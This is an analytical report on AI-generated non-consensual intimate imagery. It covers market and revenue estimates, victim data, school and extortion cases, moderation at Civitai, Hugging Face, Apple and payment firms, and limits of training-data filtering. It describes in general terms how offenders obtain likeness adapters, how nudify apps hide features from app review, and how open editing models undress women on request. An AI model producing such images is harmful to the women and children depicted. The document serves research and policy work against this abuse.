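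### Why the revenue figures are so far apart

The Tech Transparency Project reported that the 135 apps in its study had earned $3.9 billion. In July 2025, Mantzarlis and the researcher Santiago Lakatos had estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) that the nudify economy was worth up to $36 million a year. (Ding and colleagues cite this as more than $36 million, but the original gives it as a maximum.) The later figure is over a hundred times larger, mainly because the two figures measure different things.

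| | Indicator, July 2025 | Tech Transparency Project, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses counted | 85 websites that sold fake nudes as a service | 135 phone apps that could make sexual images of a real person |
| Revenue counted | Estimated sales by nudify websites | All worldwide revenue from the apps, whatever customers used them for |
| Period | One year | Apparently since each app's release |
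| Total | Up to $36 million | $3.9 billion |

The $3.9 billion includes money from people who paid for an app to improve their holiday photographs, if the same app can also undress people. The 5.5 billion downloads also include such users.

The Tech Transparency Project's revenue totals depend heavily on which apps it counts. In January 2026 it found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store, with revenue of $117 million. *Dangerous by Design*, a later investigation by the Project, gave lifetime revenue of $122 million for another set of apps. The October total was about thirty times higher, most likely because those searches brought in some very popular general photo and video editors, since sales of fake nudes did not rise that much in a few months.

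The $3.9 billion is a useful measure of how much money passes through apps that lack adequate safeguards. It is almost meaningless as an estimate of spending on NCII without the share of customers who made sexual images of real people, which nobody has published. If 1% of the revenue came from those customers, it would amount to $39 million over the apps' lifetimes.

Indicator's figure is closer to what people pay for fake nudes, because the sites it covers exist to sell them. But it leaves out phone apps, and it predates the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's count of 181 sites, which used a broader definition. It also counts only money, so it misses people who stop after the free pictures, use a free Space or ask a chatbot.

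## Who is targeted, and what harm follows?

Women and girls make up nearly all the known targets of AI-generated NCII. They were the subjects of 96% of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, and of 95% of the attempts to sexualise someone with AI Forensics' decoy tools. Researchers who studied model repositories found that most targets were celebrities, but only 3.6% of submissions to the decoy tools showed anyone recognisable.

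### Celebrities and classmates

The tools partly explain who is targeted. People who publish an adapter usually want strangers to download it, so they have reason to choose a famous face. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate can use an image editor and needs no audience.

The share of targets who appear to be famous also depends on whether researchers count models or requests. Suppose 100 people want fake nudes of the same actress, and another 100 each want one of a different classmate. A single adapter could serve everyone in the first group, so a researcher searching a repository might find only one model, depicting a famous woman. If all 200 people used a decoy tool instead, only half of the requests would be for images of someone famous.

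The way each study identified people widens the gap further. Wagner and Cetinic's list of the people depicted left out anyone without a public record. In the decoy experiment, most faces were unrecognisable, but some of these probably belonged to minor celebrities or were invented. Neither method measures the share of all victims who are famous. Daffalla and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 94% of the people targeted in deepfake pornography were entertainers or other celebrities, but famous people are also the easiest to identify. Most of the requests on 4chan appeared to concern girlfriends, colleagues and classmates, which fits better with the decoy results.

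### Women in politics

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with a complete list of people and checking how many are targets. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, did this for 5,872 members of the European Union's 27 national parliaments. In July 2026 he used Google to search for their names on 160 domains known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covert pictures of women.

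The search linked 138 women and nine men to such material, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After adjusting for age, seniority, political leaning and other factors, Shultz estimated that the women's odds of being linked to it were 33 times the men's. Women who were ministers or party leaders were at higher risk than other women in parliament.

A politician could be counted as "exposed" even if no fake nude of them existed. The count includes leftover search records and "gateway" pages, which show a politician's biography and ordinary photographs next to a link to a nudify app. A gateway page may contain no sexual image to report, because the visitor makes the image with the app. Eight of the nine men appeared only in search records for pages that could no longer be found.

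Shultz also searched for 100 invented names, and seven matched real adult performers. That is close to the one-in-14 rate for women in parliament, so the parliamentary finding depends on how well he excluded coincidental matches. However, evidence from the United States also suggests that female politicians are targeted. In 2024, according to Ding and colleagues, the American Sunlight Project found tens of thousands of AI-generated intimate images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of whom were women.

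### What victims describe

Ding and colleagues report that earlier research found psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm. They also describe a chilling effect, in which victims withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment. In Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers*, the parents of a once sociable teenager say she became afraid to go to the grocery store or pharmacy in case other customers had seen the pictures.

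Knowing that a picture is fake does not necessarily help the person in it. A girl whose classmates made fake nude images of her when she was 14 said she felt the same shame and guilt as she would have over a real photograph, according to *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to remove it.

The most detailed figures on harm in the Foundation's report come from a 2017 survey in which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection questioned survivors of recorded child sexual abuse. Nearly 70% constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had happened. About 87% had suffered further harm, such as stalking, sexual propositions or blackmail. These people had survived physical abuse as well as its recording, so the percentages can't be applied to victims of fake nudes. Those victims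 may still fear being recognised, since a stranger may not know that a picture is fake.

Generative models can also add to the harm of past abuse. The Foundation describes "Olivia", a woman in her twenties whose abuser recorded her between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained adapters on those recordings and offered the adapters as free downloads, so others can make new images of her as a child. In December 2025, the Foundation's analysts found 202 models on one dark web forum, including some that generate likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors and young influencers.

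Some girls change their behaviour before anyone has targeted them. The Children's Commissioner for England reported that girls were posting less online to protect themselves, and compared this to avoiding walking home alone at night. In a 2024 survey by Girlguiding, 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 worried that someone might use AI to impersonate them or make fake images of them. That figure isn't limited to sexual images, and it measures worry rather than changes in behaviour, but it suggests that the effects reach well beyond those whose pictures are circulating.

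Evidence of effects on careers is harder to find. Shultz measured how many politicians were exposed, not whether any of them gave up their seats or spoke less in public. Daffalla and colleagues cite studies in which people judged the abuse more leniently when the victim was a celebrity, which could discourage well-known women from seeking help.

### Extortion

Blackmailers can now threaten someone with a fake intimate picture instead of having to obtain a real one. The Internet Watch Foundation has heard from girls who were terrified that extortionists would send manipulated nudes to their parents or friends. In 2024 it obtained a manual of more than 210 pages on blackmailing children, which recommended nudify tools.

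Nobody has measured what share of sexual extortion involves AI. By October 2026, British under-18s had made more reports of sexual extortion that year than in all of 2025, and 95% involved boys, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. The reports also include cases in which children were tricked into sending real pictures. Girls appear in nearly all the AI-generated abuse images the Foundation finds, so the rise in extortion reports is poor evidence of a rise in AI-generated NCII.

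### Children and schools

*WIRED* and Indicator mapped 88 publicly reported incidents in 28 countries in which people used AI tools to "undress" girls and young women connected with schools. The incidents affected more than 640 children. A summary of the investigation by the radio station WCBM listed nearly 30 cases in North America, more than 20 in Europe, more than 10 in South America and a dozen in Australia and East Asia combined. One case had more than 60 alleged victims. In another, the victim's school temporarily expelled her.

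The map gives only a minimum count and is a poor guide to which countries have the worst problem. WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought* includes only incidents with specific public details, mostly from English-language coverage. Many articles did not give the number of victims. In South Korea alone, Telegram networks circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes in 2024 linked to more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, according to the Internet Watch Foundation.

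Surveys pick up cases that never reach the news, but they ask very different questions:

| Survey | Finding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL, 11 countries | At least 1.2 million children had pictures of themselves turned into sexual deepfakes within a year; 1 in 25 children in some countries | Internet Watch Foundation |
| Save the Children, Spain | One in five young people said someone had made deepfake nudes of them | WIRED |
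| Thorn, a child protection group | One in eight teenagers knew someone who had been a target | WIRED |
| UK Safer Internet Centre, 2026 | 12% of those aged 13 to 17 had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others | Internet Watch Foundation |

In another survey, the Center for Democracy & Technology found that 15% of US students and 11% of teachers had heard of deepfake NCII of someone associated with their school (He and Billen, 2025, *Digital Exploitation*). These figures measure how many people had heard of a case, so the share of students who were victims could be much lower. If one girl in a school of 1,000 pupils is targeted and 150 pupils hear about it, 15% of pupils know of a case but only 0.1% are victims.

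The UNICEF and Spanish figures both concern respondents' own experiences, but the Spanish rate is five times the highest rate in the 11 countries in the UNICEF data. Differences in age, wording and time period could explain much of the gap. The 1.2 million figure is a projection from survey answers, and children who don't know that a fake of them exists can't report it.

The Internet Watch Foundation's counts rose sharply in 2026. Some come from Report Remove, which it runs with the helpline Childline so that British children can report sexual images of themselves. *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) gives the figures for faked images, and *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives those for AI-generated abuse images.

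| Count | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's reports with at least one image they believed was faked | 397 | 420 |
| Those in which analysts found illegal imagery | 221 | 268 |
| AI-generated still images that analysts classed as CSAM | 4,512 | 6,310 |

Children reported suspected fakes at about twice the 2025 rate. They apply this label themselves, and it covers any digital editing as well as AI. The option has been available only since 2025, so some of the increase may reflect greater awareness of it.

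The Foundation counts still images separately, and strangers made and circulated most of them. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. The Foundation also found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It classed 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other illegal videos.

These are counts of files, not victims. One offender can make hundreds of images of one child, and some images may show no real child. The counts also depend on where analysts look. Analysts label a file as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so the counts may exclude the most convincing fakes.

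### The minors in the decoy requests

AI Forensics first reported that 6.7% of the sexual requests to its decoys, or about 53, targeted a minor. Bouchaud and Faddoul's later technical note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, reported that up to 4.5% of all queries targeted children.

Most of the difference comes from the denominator, since 53 requests were 4.9% of all queries. The later figure would be about 49 queries, and the remaining gap of roughly four could come from revised labels. The words "up to" suggest that some ages were uncertain. By either count, about one in 20 queries sent to this ordinary-looking image editor was a request for CSAM.

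### Who makes the images, and why

In the school cases, the accused are mostly teenage boys. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a case in Spain in which 11 boys made or circulated images of 20 victims aged 11 to 17, and another in Romania in which one pupil targeted 11 girls he knew. In Iowa, prosecutors charged four boys in juvenile court over fake nudes of 44 girls. More than 80% of the people South Korean police arrested in the 2024 crisis were teenagers.

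Arrests probably overstate the share of makers who are teenagers. A boy who shares a picture around his school is easy to trace, while an adult who keeps one on his own computer may never be noticed.

Young people can find deepfake technology without going to specialist forums. In a survey reported by Education Week (2025), 71% of the respondents who had made deepfake imagery of others said they found the technology on social media, and 53% said they used a search engine.

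Perpetrators' motives vary. Indicator found boys who seemed unaware of the harm they could cause, although boys facing punishment have good reason to claim ignorance. *Market News* reports that experts who spoke to *WIRED* named humiliation, revenge, social control and peer pressure as well as sexual interest. The Romanian pupil was reportedly trying to exercise power over girls he knew. This fits the mixture of sexual gratification and contempt that Han and colleagues found among adult buyers on Mr.DeepFakes.

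Some of the abuse takes place within relationships. Butler, who found celebrity adapters circulating on 4chan, sees a "strong link" between NCII and domestic violence (University of Florida, *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images*, 2026). A controlling partner often has plenty of photographs of the victim, knows who she would least want to see a fake, and can use one to stop her from leaving.

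Adults who make CSAM on dark web forums behave differently from schoolboys. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts saw them warn one another against cloud services, where a company might identify them, and recommend models that run on their own computers. Many share what they make for free. One prolific maker had received more than 3,000 thanks on a single forum, so status appears to be a reward. Others sell the images. Hugh Nelson, whom a British court convicted in 2024, sold abuse images he had made from ordinary photographs of real children, though he also gave some away.

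### Does an image nobody else sees wrong the person in it?

Some campaigners and researchers count creating a fake nude as abuse in its own right. In their view, a man who makes one of a colleague has wronged her even if he shows it to nobody and later deletes it, and she never finds out.

Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, base their case on dignity. They distinguish harm to viewers, whom a deepfake may deceive, from harm to the person shown, whose likeness someone has used in a way she did not agree to. The second harm occurs even if nobody believes the picture is real, so a "made with AI" label does little for her, and forums that openly call their pictures fake still do harm. On this view, the man wronged his colleague by using her likeness as sexual material without her agreement. Similarly,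 most people would say that secretly filming a woman in a changing room wrongs her even if she never finds out.

One argument for punishing only sharing or threats is that if a man generates a nude image of a colleague and never shares it, nothing in her life has changed. The law does not punish him for a sexual fantasy about her or a private sketch, though she might object to both. Unlike a hidden-camera recording, a generated nude reveals nothing about her real body. Enforcement is also a concern, because police could usually find an unshared image only by searching someone's devices, and a broad offence could give many teenagers criminal records.

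Similar concerns have influenced the law even on CSAM. A US district court ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM, but it did not extend that protection to production, so the ruling offers only limited support for a right to make such images. The Council of the European Union has proposed an exemption for "personal use".

Supporters of a creation offence can reply that a realistic image differs from a fantasy because other people can find, steal or copy it. Fewer of these images stay private than it seems, because anyone who uses a nudify site or a Telegram bot sends the woman's photograph to a stranger's server, and the operator may keep both the photograph and the result. If an offence occurs only when someone shares the image, it may by then be too late to recover every copy.

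Opponents can answer that these arguments are about risk. Such arguments may justify banning nudify services or making it an offence to create an image with intent to share it, but they don't show that a man who makes an image on his own computer and then deletes it has wronged anyone.

Testimony from victims can't settle whether an image harms someone who doesn't know about it, because everyone who describes the shame or fear knows about the image. Qiwei and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which Meta's Oversight Board, the body that reviews the company's moderation, wrote that "the harms stem from the sharing and viewing of these images". This supports their criticism of labels but is little help in judging an image nobody shares. The argument that creating the image is itself wrong has to rest on consent, and the hidden-camera comparison strengthens it considerably. Someone can accept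 that argument and still doubt that the police should pursue every case.

The case for a ban on private creation is stronger when the picture shows a child, who cannot consent. The Internet Watch Foundation rejects the arguments that wholly synthetic material has no real victim and that it might give offenders a harmless substitute. It says that offenders have trained models on recordings of real abuse, including Olivia's, and that there is no evidence that the substitute works. It also cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 CSAM users by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 44% said that viewing the material had made them think about seeking contact with children and 37% said they had sought it. The survey predates today's image generators, and it cannot establish that viewing caused the contact, since people already inclined to abuse children may also be more likely to view such material.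 The objection to using a real child's likeness doesn't depend on that evidence.

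## What have the platforms banned, and did the bans work?

Civitai no longer allows models of real people, Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, and Apple, Google and Meta prohibit nudify apps or advertisements for them. The bans have removed tens of thousands of models, and far fewer apps, from public view. But thousands of the models reappeared on another site within two months, and nobody has measured whether people now make fewer fake nudes.

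### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

A moderator can see what a photograph shows, but a model can produce an almost unlimited number of pictures, and the moderator never sees the ones that people make at home. Gorwa and Veale say a platform could instead consider what the maker intended the model for, what people have already done with it, and what they could do or are likely to do with it. They liken these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility for harm that a person neither intended nor knew about).

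A platform can reach different decisions about the same file depending on which of these it considers:

| Basis for the decision | Actress's likeness adapter with a tame public page | General photo editor |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Allow it, unless the maker admits a sexual purpose | Allow it |
| Known misuse | Remove it once someone shows that people use it for nudes | Hard to decide, since other users may be restoring family photographs |
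| Likely use | Depends on how often people load such adapters into nude generators, which nobody knows | Depends on whether it undresses people when a tester asks |

Intended use is the easiest to check, because a moderator only has to read the title and description, but it is also the easiest to hide. To learn about actual misuse, a platform has to follow what happens on other sites. Predicting misuse takes technical staff and time.

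Downloaded copies of a model also keep working after the model is deleted. After DeepNude's makers withdrew it in 2019, GitHub quickly removed the versions that other people had uploaded, but Gorwa and Veale found several imitations on GitHub four years later.

Platforms often restrict a model rather than delete it. They can leave it out of search results, require visitors to log in, or turn off its browser demo. GitHub appears to have required a login for a popular face-swapping program in 2018 and dropped the requirement the following year. Such obstacles may deter someone acting on impulse, but a determined user has to get past them only once. Hugging Face staff blocked the text model trained on hateful forum posts after failing to find a licence or access rule that would restrict it to research.

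### Civitai's rules, from pictures to models

Civitai started with almost no moderation. In January 2023, when users asked about its legal responsibilities, staff replied that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting service and that none of the team were lawyers. Some users were already complaining about models that produced images of underage-looking girls.

The company published detailed rules in the middle of that year. It banned mature or suggestive pictures of real people, who could appear only in clothes that would satisfy a "conservative high school dress code". Amazon's image-recognition software scanned every upload for mature content. If a model was labelled as representing a real person or a minor, a human moderator was supposed to review new pictures made with it before they appeared on the site.

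According to Gorwa and Veale, that review seems to have applied only when uploaders chose to label their models, which someone making sexual images of children was unlikely to do. Staff also seemed more reluctant to ban people who broke the rules than to remove their models and pictures. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees at the time.

Over the next two years, Civitai extended its rules from finished pictures to requests and then to the models themselves:

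| When | What Civitai banned or changed | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Banned mature or suggestive pictures of real people | Publish and download likeness models |
| November 2023 | Applied its content rules to pictures generated on the site, seemingly even if users never posted them | Make the same pictures on their own computers |
| August 2024 | Banned bounties for real people | Upload and download likeness models without a bounty |
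| May 2025 | Banned models of real people | Use and share copies they had already saved |
| After May 2025 | Stopped users from spending SFW Buzz on adult images | Pay for adult images of invented characters with a different kind of Buzz |
| April 2026 | Moved adult material to a second address, according to a buyer's guide | Use both sites |

Users had plenty of warning that models might disappear. One wrote in 2023 that he had just spent an hour downloading every celebrity model on his list of favourites. In April 2024 Civitai launched Vault, a private storage service, with the promise that "even if your favorite resource is deleted from Civitai you retain access". If Civitai kept that promise after May 2025, it was storing likeness models for customers it no longer allowed to publish them.

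The bounty ban did not stop requests for content depicting real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* includes some that members posted after August 2024. These requests were public, so a moderator could have found them by reading the bounty pages. The study doesn't establish how many requests the ban prevented.

The ban on models went much further, because Civitai deleted at least 50,000 that it already hosted. A year later, Wang and colleagues found 935 openly advertised listings, but that total doesn't show how well Civitai enforced the ban because it includes listings from seven other sites with their own rules.

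### The part played by payment firms

In 2024, Gorwa and Veale predicted that governments and campaigners might put pressure on the worst marketplaces through the businesses that host them, advertise on them or process their payments, since even a site that ignores complaints needs such businesses. Civitai had become more exposed to such pressure in late 2023, when it announced tokens that users could buy and spend on the site.

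Events in May 2025 fit the prediction. Civitai lost its card processor and, days later, banned models of real people, which it had not done despite two years of bad publicity. The company also cited new laws, and the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act only weeks earlier, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. But losing card payments immediately cost the company money, because it earned most of its income by selling image generation.

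Critics often object that payment firms also drive out lawful adult work. A performer may train an adapter on her own photographs and sell the pictures, and an illustrator may draw explicit scenes of invented adults. Neither has made NCII, but a general ban on real people's likenesses applies equally to the performer and to someone who copies her face without permission, and restrictions on pornography, such as Tensor.Art's, also affect the illustrator.

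Payment firms have little reason to make finer distinctions. A card processor can drop a site without establishing that any particular model shows a real woman who did not consent. The creators who lose income are customers of the site, not of the processor, so they may have nobody to appeal to. Defenders of the pressure can reply that a victim may also have nobody to appeal to when a marketplace ignores her, and that no firm should have to handle money for a business that profits from her picture.

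Pressure from payment firms works best on companies that want to keep ordinary card payments and have other business to protect. It works less well on nudify sites, which have turned to cryptocurrency intermediaries, and on people who share adapters for free and so have no payments to lose. Payment firms therefore have the most influence over large mixed sites, where adult creators who have done nothing wrong also work.

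A better process would let creators contest a removal. GitHub moved toward this after the American recording industry demanded in 2020 that it remove a program for downloading YouTube videos. GitHub complied, then restored the program after taking legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar demands. An adult performer would also need a reliable way to prove that she is the person the model depicts and has agreed to it.

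### Where the banned models went

In July 2025, 404 Media found at least 5,000 models on Hugging Face that Civitai had deleted, about a tenth of all those Civitai had removed. More may have survived in private chat groups or on home computers, which nobody has searched in a similar way.

*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025), an investigation by the AI publication Transformer, found that just a few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the copied material. One prolific uploader's profile mentioned a project to archive Civitai. The 5,000 models therefore show that a few determined people can preserve a large collection, not that thousands of Civitai's users moved to Hugging Face.

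At least one model that reporters found on Hugging Face predated Civitai's ban, so the ban did not cause its upload. Its maker aimed it explicitly at producing sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. By late July it had been on the site for almost five months, so it went up around the beginning of March, nearly three months before Civitai acted.

The number of copied likeness models is a poor guide to how much people used them. Reporters would have found the same 5,000 files whether downloads had fallen by 90% after the move or risen by 10%. To measure the ban's effect, researchers would need download counts for the same models on both sites before and after May 2025. Those counts would still miss people who kept using adapters they had saved or switched to image-editing models.

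The ban may have reduced casual use. Civitai displayed large sample pictures beside each model, and users quoted by Gorwa and Veale preferred it to Hugging Face because they could see at a glance what a model produced. A file called "Test model" on a site without such a gallery is much harder to find by accident. But Transformer's reporters easily found the material, because a public search tool covered the Civitai archive and led to the copies.

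Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found more activity on three other forums after Mr.DeepFakes closed, which weakly supports the view that people just go elsewhere. Some alternatives may be even harder to moderate. One marketplace launched in 2023 used peer-to-peer software, which spreads files across its users' computers so that no company can remove them. That year, people also put Meta's LLaMA language model on a file-sharing network, although Meta had intended it only for approved researchers.

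### Hugging Face's rules and how it enforces them

Hugging Face had no public terms of service when it began hosting models. Its first terms, dated May 2021, let it remove anything at its discretion but gave few details. In August 2022 it set rules for comments and discussions, but only invited feedback on how to treat models and datasets. In June 2023 it adopted one set of rules for all content. Staff would now consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

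On paper, these rules were stricter than Civitai's. By August 2023 they prohibited all sexual content involving minors, and sexual content used or created for harassment or without the explicit consent of the people shown. A separate rule prohibited any content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. Read literally, that would rule out an unauthorised adapter of an actress even if its page showed no sexual images of her. Civitai allowed such adapters for nearly two more years.

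Hugging Face only partly enforced its policy against the copied models. More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still online, and Transformer found dozens with filenames that described pornographic images of named celebrities. Its reporters sent Hugging Face every web address they had reviewed. The company removed some of the models but left others, including a video model of the same young actress whose description referred to a film released when she was 15. It didn't ban the most prolific uploaders, and another brief search found many more models from their accounts.

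Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Transformer that the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked anyone who knew of such content to report it. She did not say whether staff were doing their own searches for these models or why they had done nothing since 404 Media's article. The partial removals suggest that in this case Hugging Face checked only the addresses it received, not the rest of each account.

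Hugging Face has acted against models of a named person before. In 2022 and 2023 it removed models related to Xi Jinping, China's leader, including one that apparently let users make him sing. Staff justified the 2023 removal by citing the underlying software's licence, which prohibited political use. It is still unclear whether any government was involved. Hugging Face can evidently remove a likeness model when it decides to, but a broad power of removal can also suppress satire. Gorwa and Veale are therefore sceptical that the company should enforce whatever unusual conditions a developer writes into a licence.

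AI Forensics' findings of July 2026, published without a reply from Hugging Face, raise a different problem, because the seven editing models that undressed a woman on request were not models of any particular person. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, contrasts them with Gemini and ChatGPT, which refuse such requests. Those two do not always refuse, since *WIRED* had earlier reported users putting women into bikinis, but their refusals show that an operator can block a plainly worded request.

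### Apple's new guideline

Apple revised its App Store rules on 16 October 2026, after months of warnings. In January, the Tech Transparency Project had reported dozens of nudify apps in the store. In April, it reported that Apple's search suggestions and advertisements were directing users to them (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Gangwar estimates 483 million combined downloads for about 38 such apps found in Apple's and Google's stores earlier in the year, though many users may have wanted only an ordinary photo editor. San Francisco officials had also demanded that Apple remove eight apps, according to *Deepfake Protection* (2026) by CaraComp, a facial-recognition vendor.

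The revision made three changes. Apple added NCII, including AI-generated NCII, to its guideline on apps that let people create or share content. It added guideline 2.5.19 against apps that behave differently after approval than during review. It also said it would remove apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children, and block them from other distribution channels.

*Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) compares Apple's announcement with the guideline it summarizes, which is weaker. In the announcement, Apple told developers that they must "proactively prevent and remove" non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The guideline lists NCII among the problems that some apps present, then asks for four safeguards that Apple already required: a filter, a way to report content, a way to block abusive users, and published contact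 details. A developer who lacks suitable safeguards, or who ignores a violation after Apple points it out, "may be considered" in breach of the code of conduct.

The penalties for disguised apps are clearer. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that developers who hide a nudify feature until after approval can lose their membership of Apple's developer programme as well as the app. That should worry developers with a successful business under the same account, but it may not deter operators who expect to lose accounts.

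Apple acknowledged that its rules already prohibited nudify apps and hidden features. The software developer Michael Tsai argues in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026) that this is the update's main weakness, since reviewers can only punish such deception afterwards. The network that *WIRED* exposed in November supports his argument. Its apps sent details such as the user's language and where the user had come from to the server that controlled which version opened. Clicking one of the network's ads on Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version, so a reviewer who opened the app in the usual way would probably have seen only pet portraits.

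### What the app stores and Meta removed

The Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) says the researchers in that investigation identified 444 related app records. On 11 September 2026, they could still find 27 of the apps on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store. At most about 11% of the records therefore matched an app that was still available, though the 444 had never all been on sale at once.

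That low share doesn't mean enforcement was working. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week, so at its busiest the operator could have taken only days to replace the 19 that Apple removed. Google Play's rules prohibit non-consensual sexual content, including deepfakes. Google had removed most of the network's apps from its store, but similar ones kept appearing.

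Banning one advertiser may achieve little, as Meta's experience shows. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) includes a summary saying that Meta told *WIRED* it had banned the network's operator in 2025. Yet 林 reports that researchers found more than 84,000 advertisements from January 2026 onwards whose wording and other features matched the network's. Imitators may have placed some of them, but even a much smaller number would mean that the operator, or someone using the same methods, could easily open new accounts. Telegram has the same difficulty with nudify bots, whose operators often advertise replacements in advance.

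Stricter enforcement can also hurt honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of Apple's App Review whom Tsai quotes, says that only Apple's fraud team used to close accounts for dishonesty, and that its job was to gather evidence. Since about the middle of 2026, he has seen reviewers close accounts themselves. He describes a letter in which Apple accused the developer of an AI photo app of misleading behaviour without naming an app, a date or an example. Shoemaker no longer works at Apple and can't see what evidence it has, but a developer who receives a letter like this has no way to show that Apple made a mistake.

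Critics also accuse Apple of sparing large companies. CaraComp notes that X and Grok were still in the App Store in October, despite the pictures Grok had made in December and January. Under Apple's guideline, X could argue that it added safeguards once the problem became known, but the sexualised deepfakes that *WIRED* found in June weaken that defence. Apple might have been less patient with a small developer with the same record.

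### Should hosts answer for what people do with models?

Hugging Face and similar companies can argue that they provide infrastructure, much as a library or a telephone network does. Most of what they host has nothing to do with sexual images. Open-weight models also let outsiders examine how the technology works, and Hugging Face's own researchers have used this access to study bias in image generators. On this view, the blame belongs to the person who chooses to make a fake nude of a classmate.

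The number of models strengthens the argument, since Hugging Face holds more than 3 million and no staff could examine each one for every possible harm. Gorwa and Veale agree that marketplaces shouldn't try. If a host were responsible for everything users might do with a model, it would have good reason to remove anything doubtful, including satire, research tools and lawful adult work. Some users would then move to services with no moderators.

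Computer security has a precedent for hosting dangerous tools. Researchers publish working attack code so that others can test their defences, and GitHub hosts much of it. After a dispute in 2021 over code it had removed, GitHub considered banning code that supported ongoing attacks, but settled on a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malicious software in attacks. A model host could make a similar distinction. Someone building a nudity filter may need to test it on a model that produces nudes, but doesn't need the host to offer that model to every visitor as a one-click tool.

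The case against neutrality is that these companies don't only store files, but also rank models, make them searchable and run them. Hugging Face charges by the hour for more powerful hardware on Spaces, and Civitai sells image generation. Nobody has published how much of either company's revenue comes from NCII. The share is probably tiny for Hugging Face, but a company can be responsible for a service it runs even if the profit is small.

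Hosts can also act, and some of the checks take little effort. Hugging Face could repeat AI Forensics' single-request test on every leading image editor and turn off the browser version of those that fail, while leaving the files available to researchers. Hugging Face is worth almost $13 billion, so it has less excuse for not doing this than Civitai did in 2023, when it had a handful of staff.

The neutrality argument is therefore most convincing when a host only stores a general-purpose model. It is weaker when a tool runs on the host's own servers, where the host can check each request. It has little force once someone has reported a model with a real woman's name and a pornographic description.

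Gorwa and Veale suggest ways to make such reports easier to act on. Marketplaces could publish a standard form listing the evidence they need, such as test results or proof of misuse on another site, and prioritize reports from trusted outside groups. They could also search descriptions for warning signs and employ people to look for abusive models. These measures would help with an editor that looks ordinary and needs some testing to show its risks. The models that Transformer reported needed much less investigation, because most had a filename or description showing that their makers had designed them for use with pornographic image generators, and Hugging Face had the address of every one.

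## Which technical measures work, and where do they fail?

Technical measures work best when a company runs the model on its own servers, where it can check every request and result. Further training can restore abilities that a developer removed, so these measures work worst on models that people have already downloaded. Researchers have also found promising ways to detect abusive adapters and hosted tools automatically, but these methods are wrong often enough that people still have to check the results.

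### Removing images from the training data

Image models learn to generate images like those in their training data, so developers can try to exclude harmful images from that data. Removing known CSAM is the obvious first step. A US Senate bill described in the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidance on how to do this.

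Removing CSAM from training data is not enough, because models can combine things that appear only separately in that data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blond people in glasses. The models could still generate pictures of blond people in glasses. In the same way, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if there was none in its training data.

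Developers therefore have to remove either sexual images or images of children from the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out the pictures that software had scored as most likely to be NSFW, but people still got explicit images from the model, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). The study itself tested removing images of children, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit".

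Researchers first compared more than 20 automated methods for finding pictures of children. The best found 93.9% of them in one test collection, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures that contained no child. The 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures in a training set of billions.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch, with and without the filter. They could not lawfully try to generate CSAM, so they used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in, with the glasses taking the place of sexual content. They measured difficulty by the number of attempts someone would need. If a share r of single attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

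1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With the filtered models, at most 12 attempts gave a 95% chance of success, so more than a fifth of single attempts worked. Filtering did make the children in the pictures look about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models. But a model makes a picture in seconds, so having to try 12 times would deter few people.

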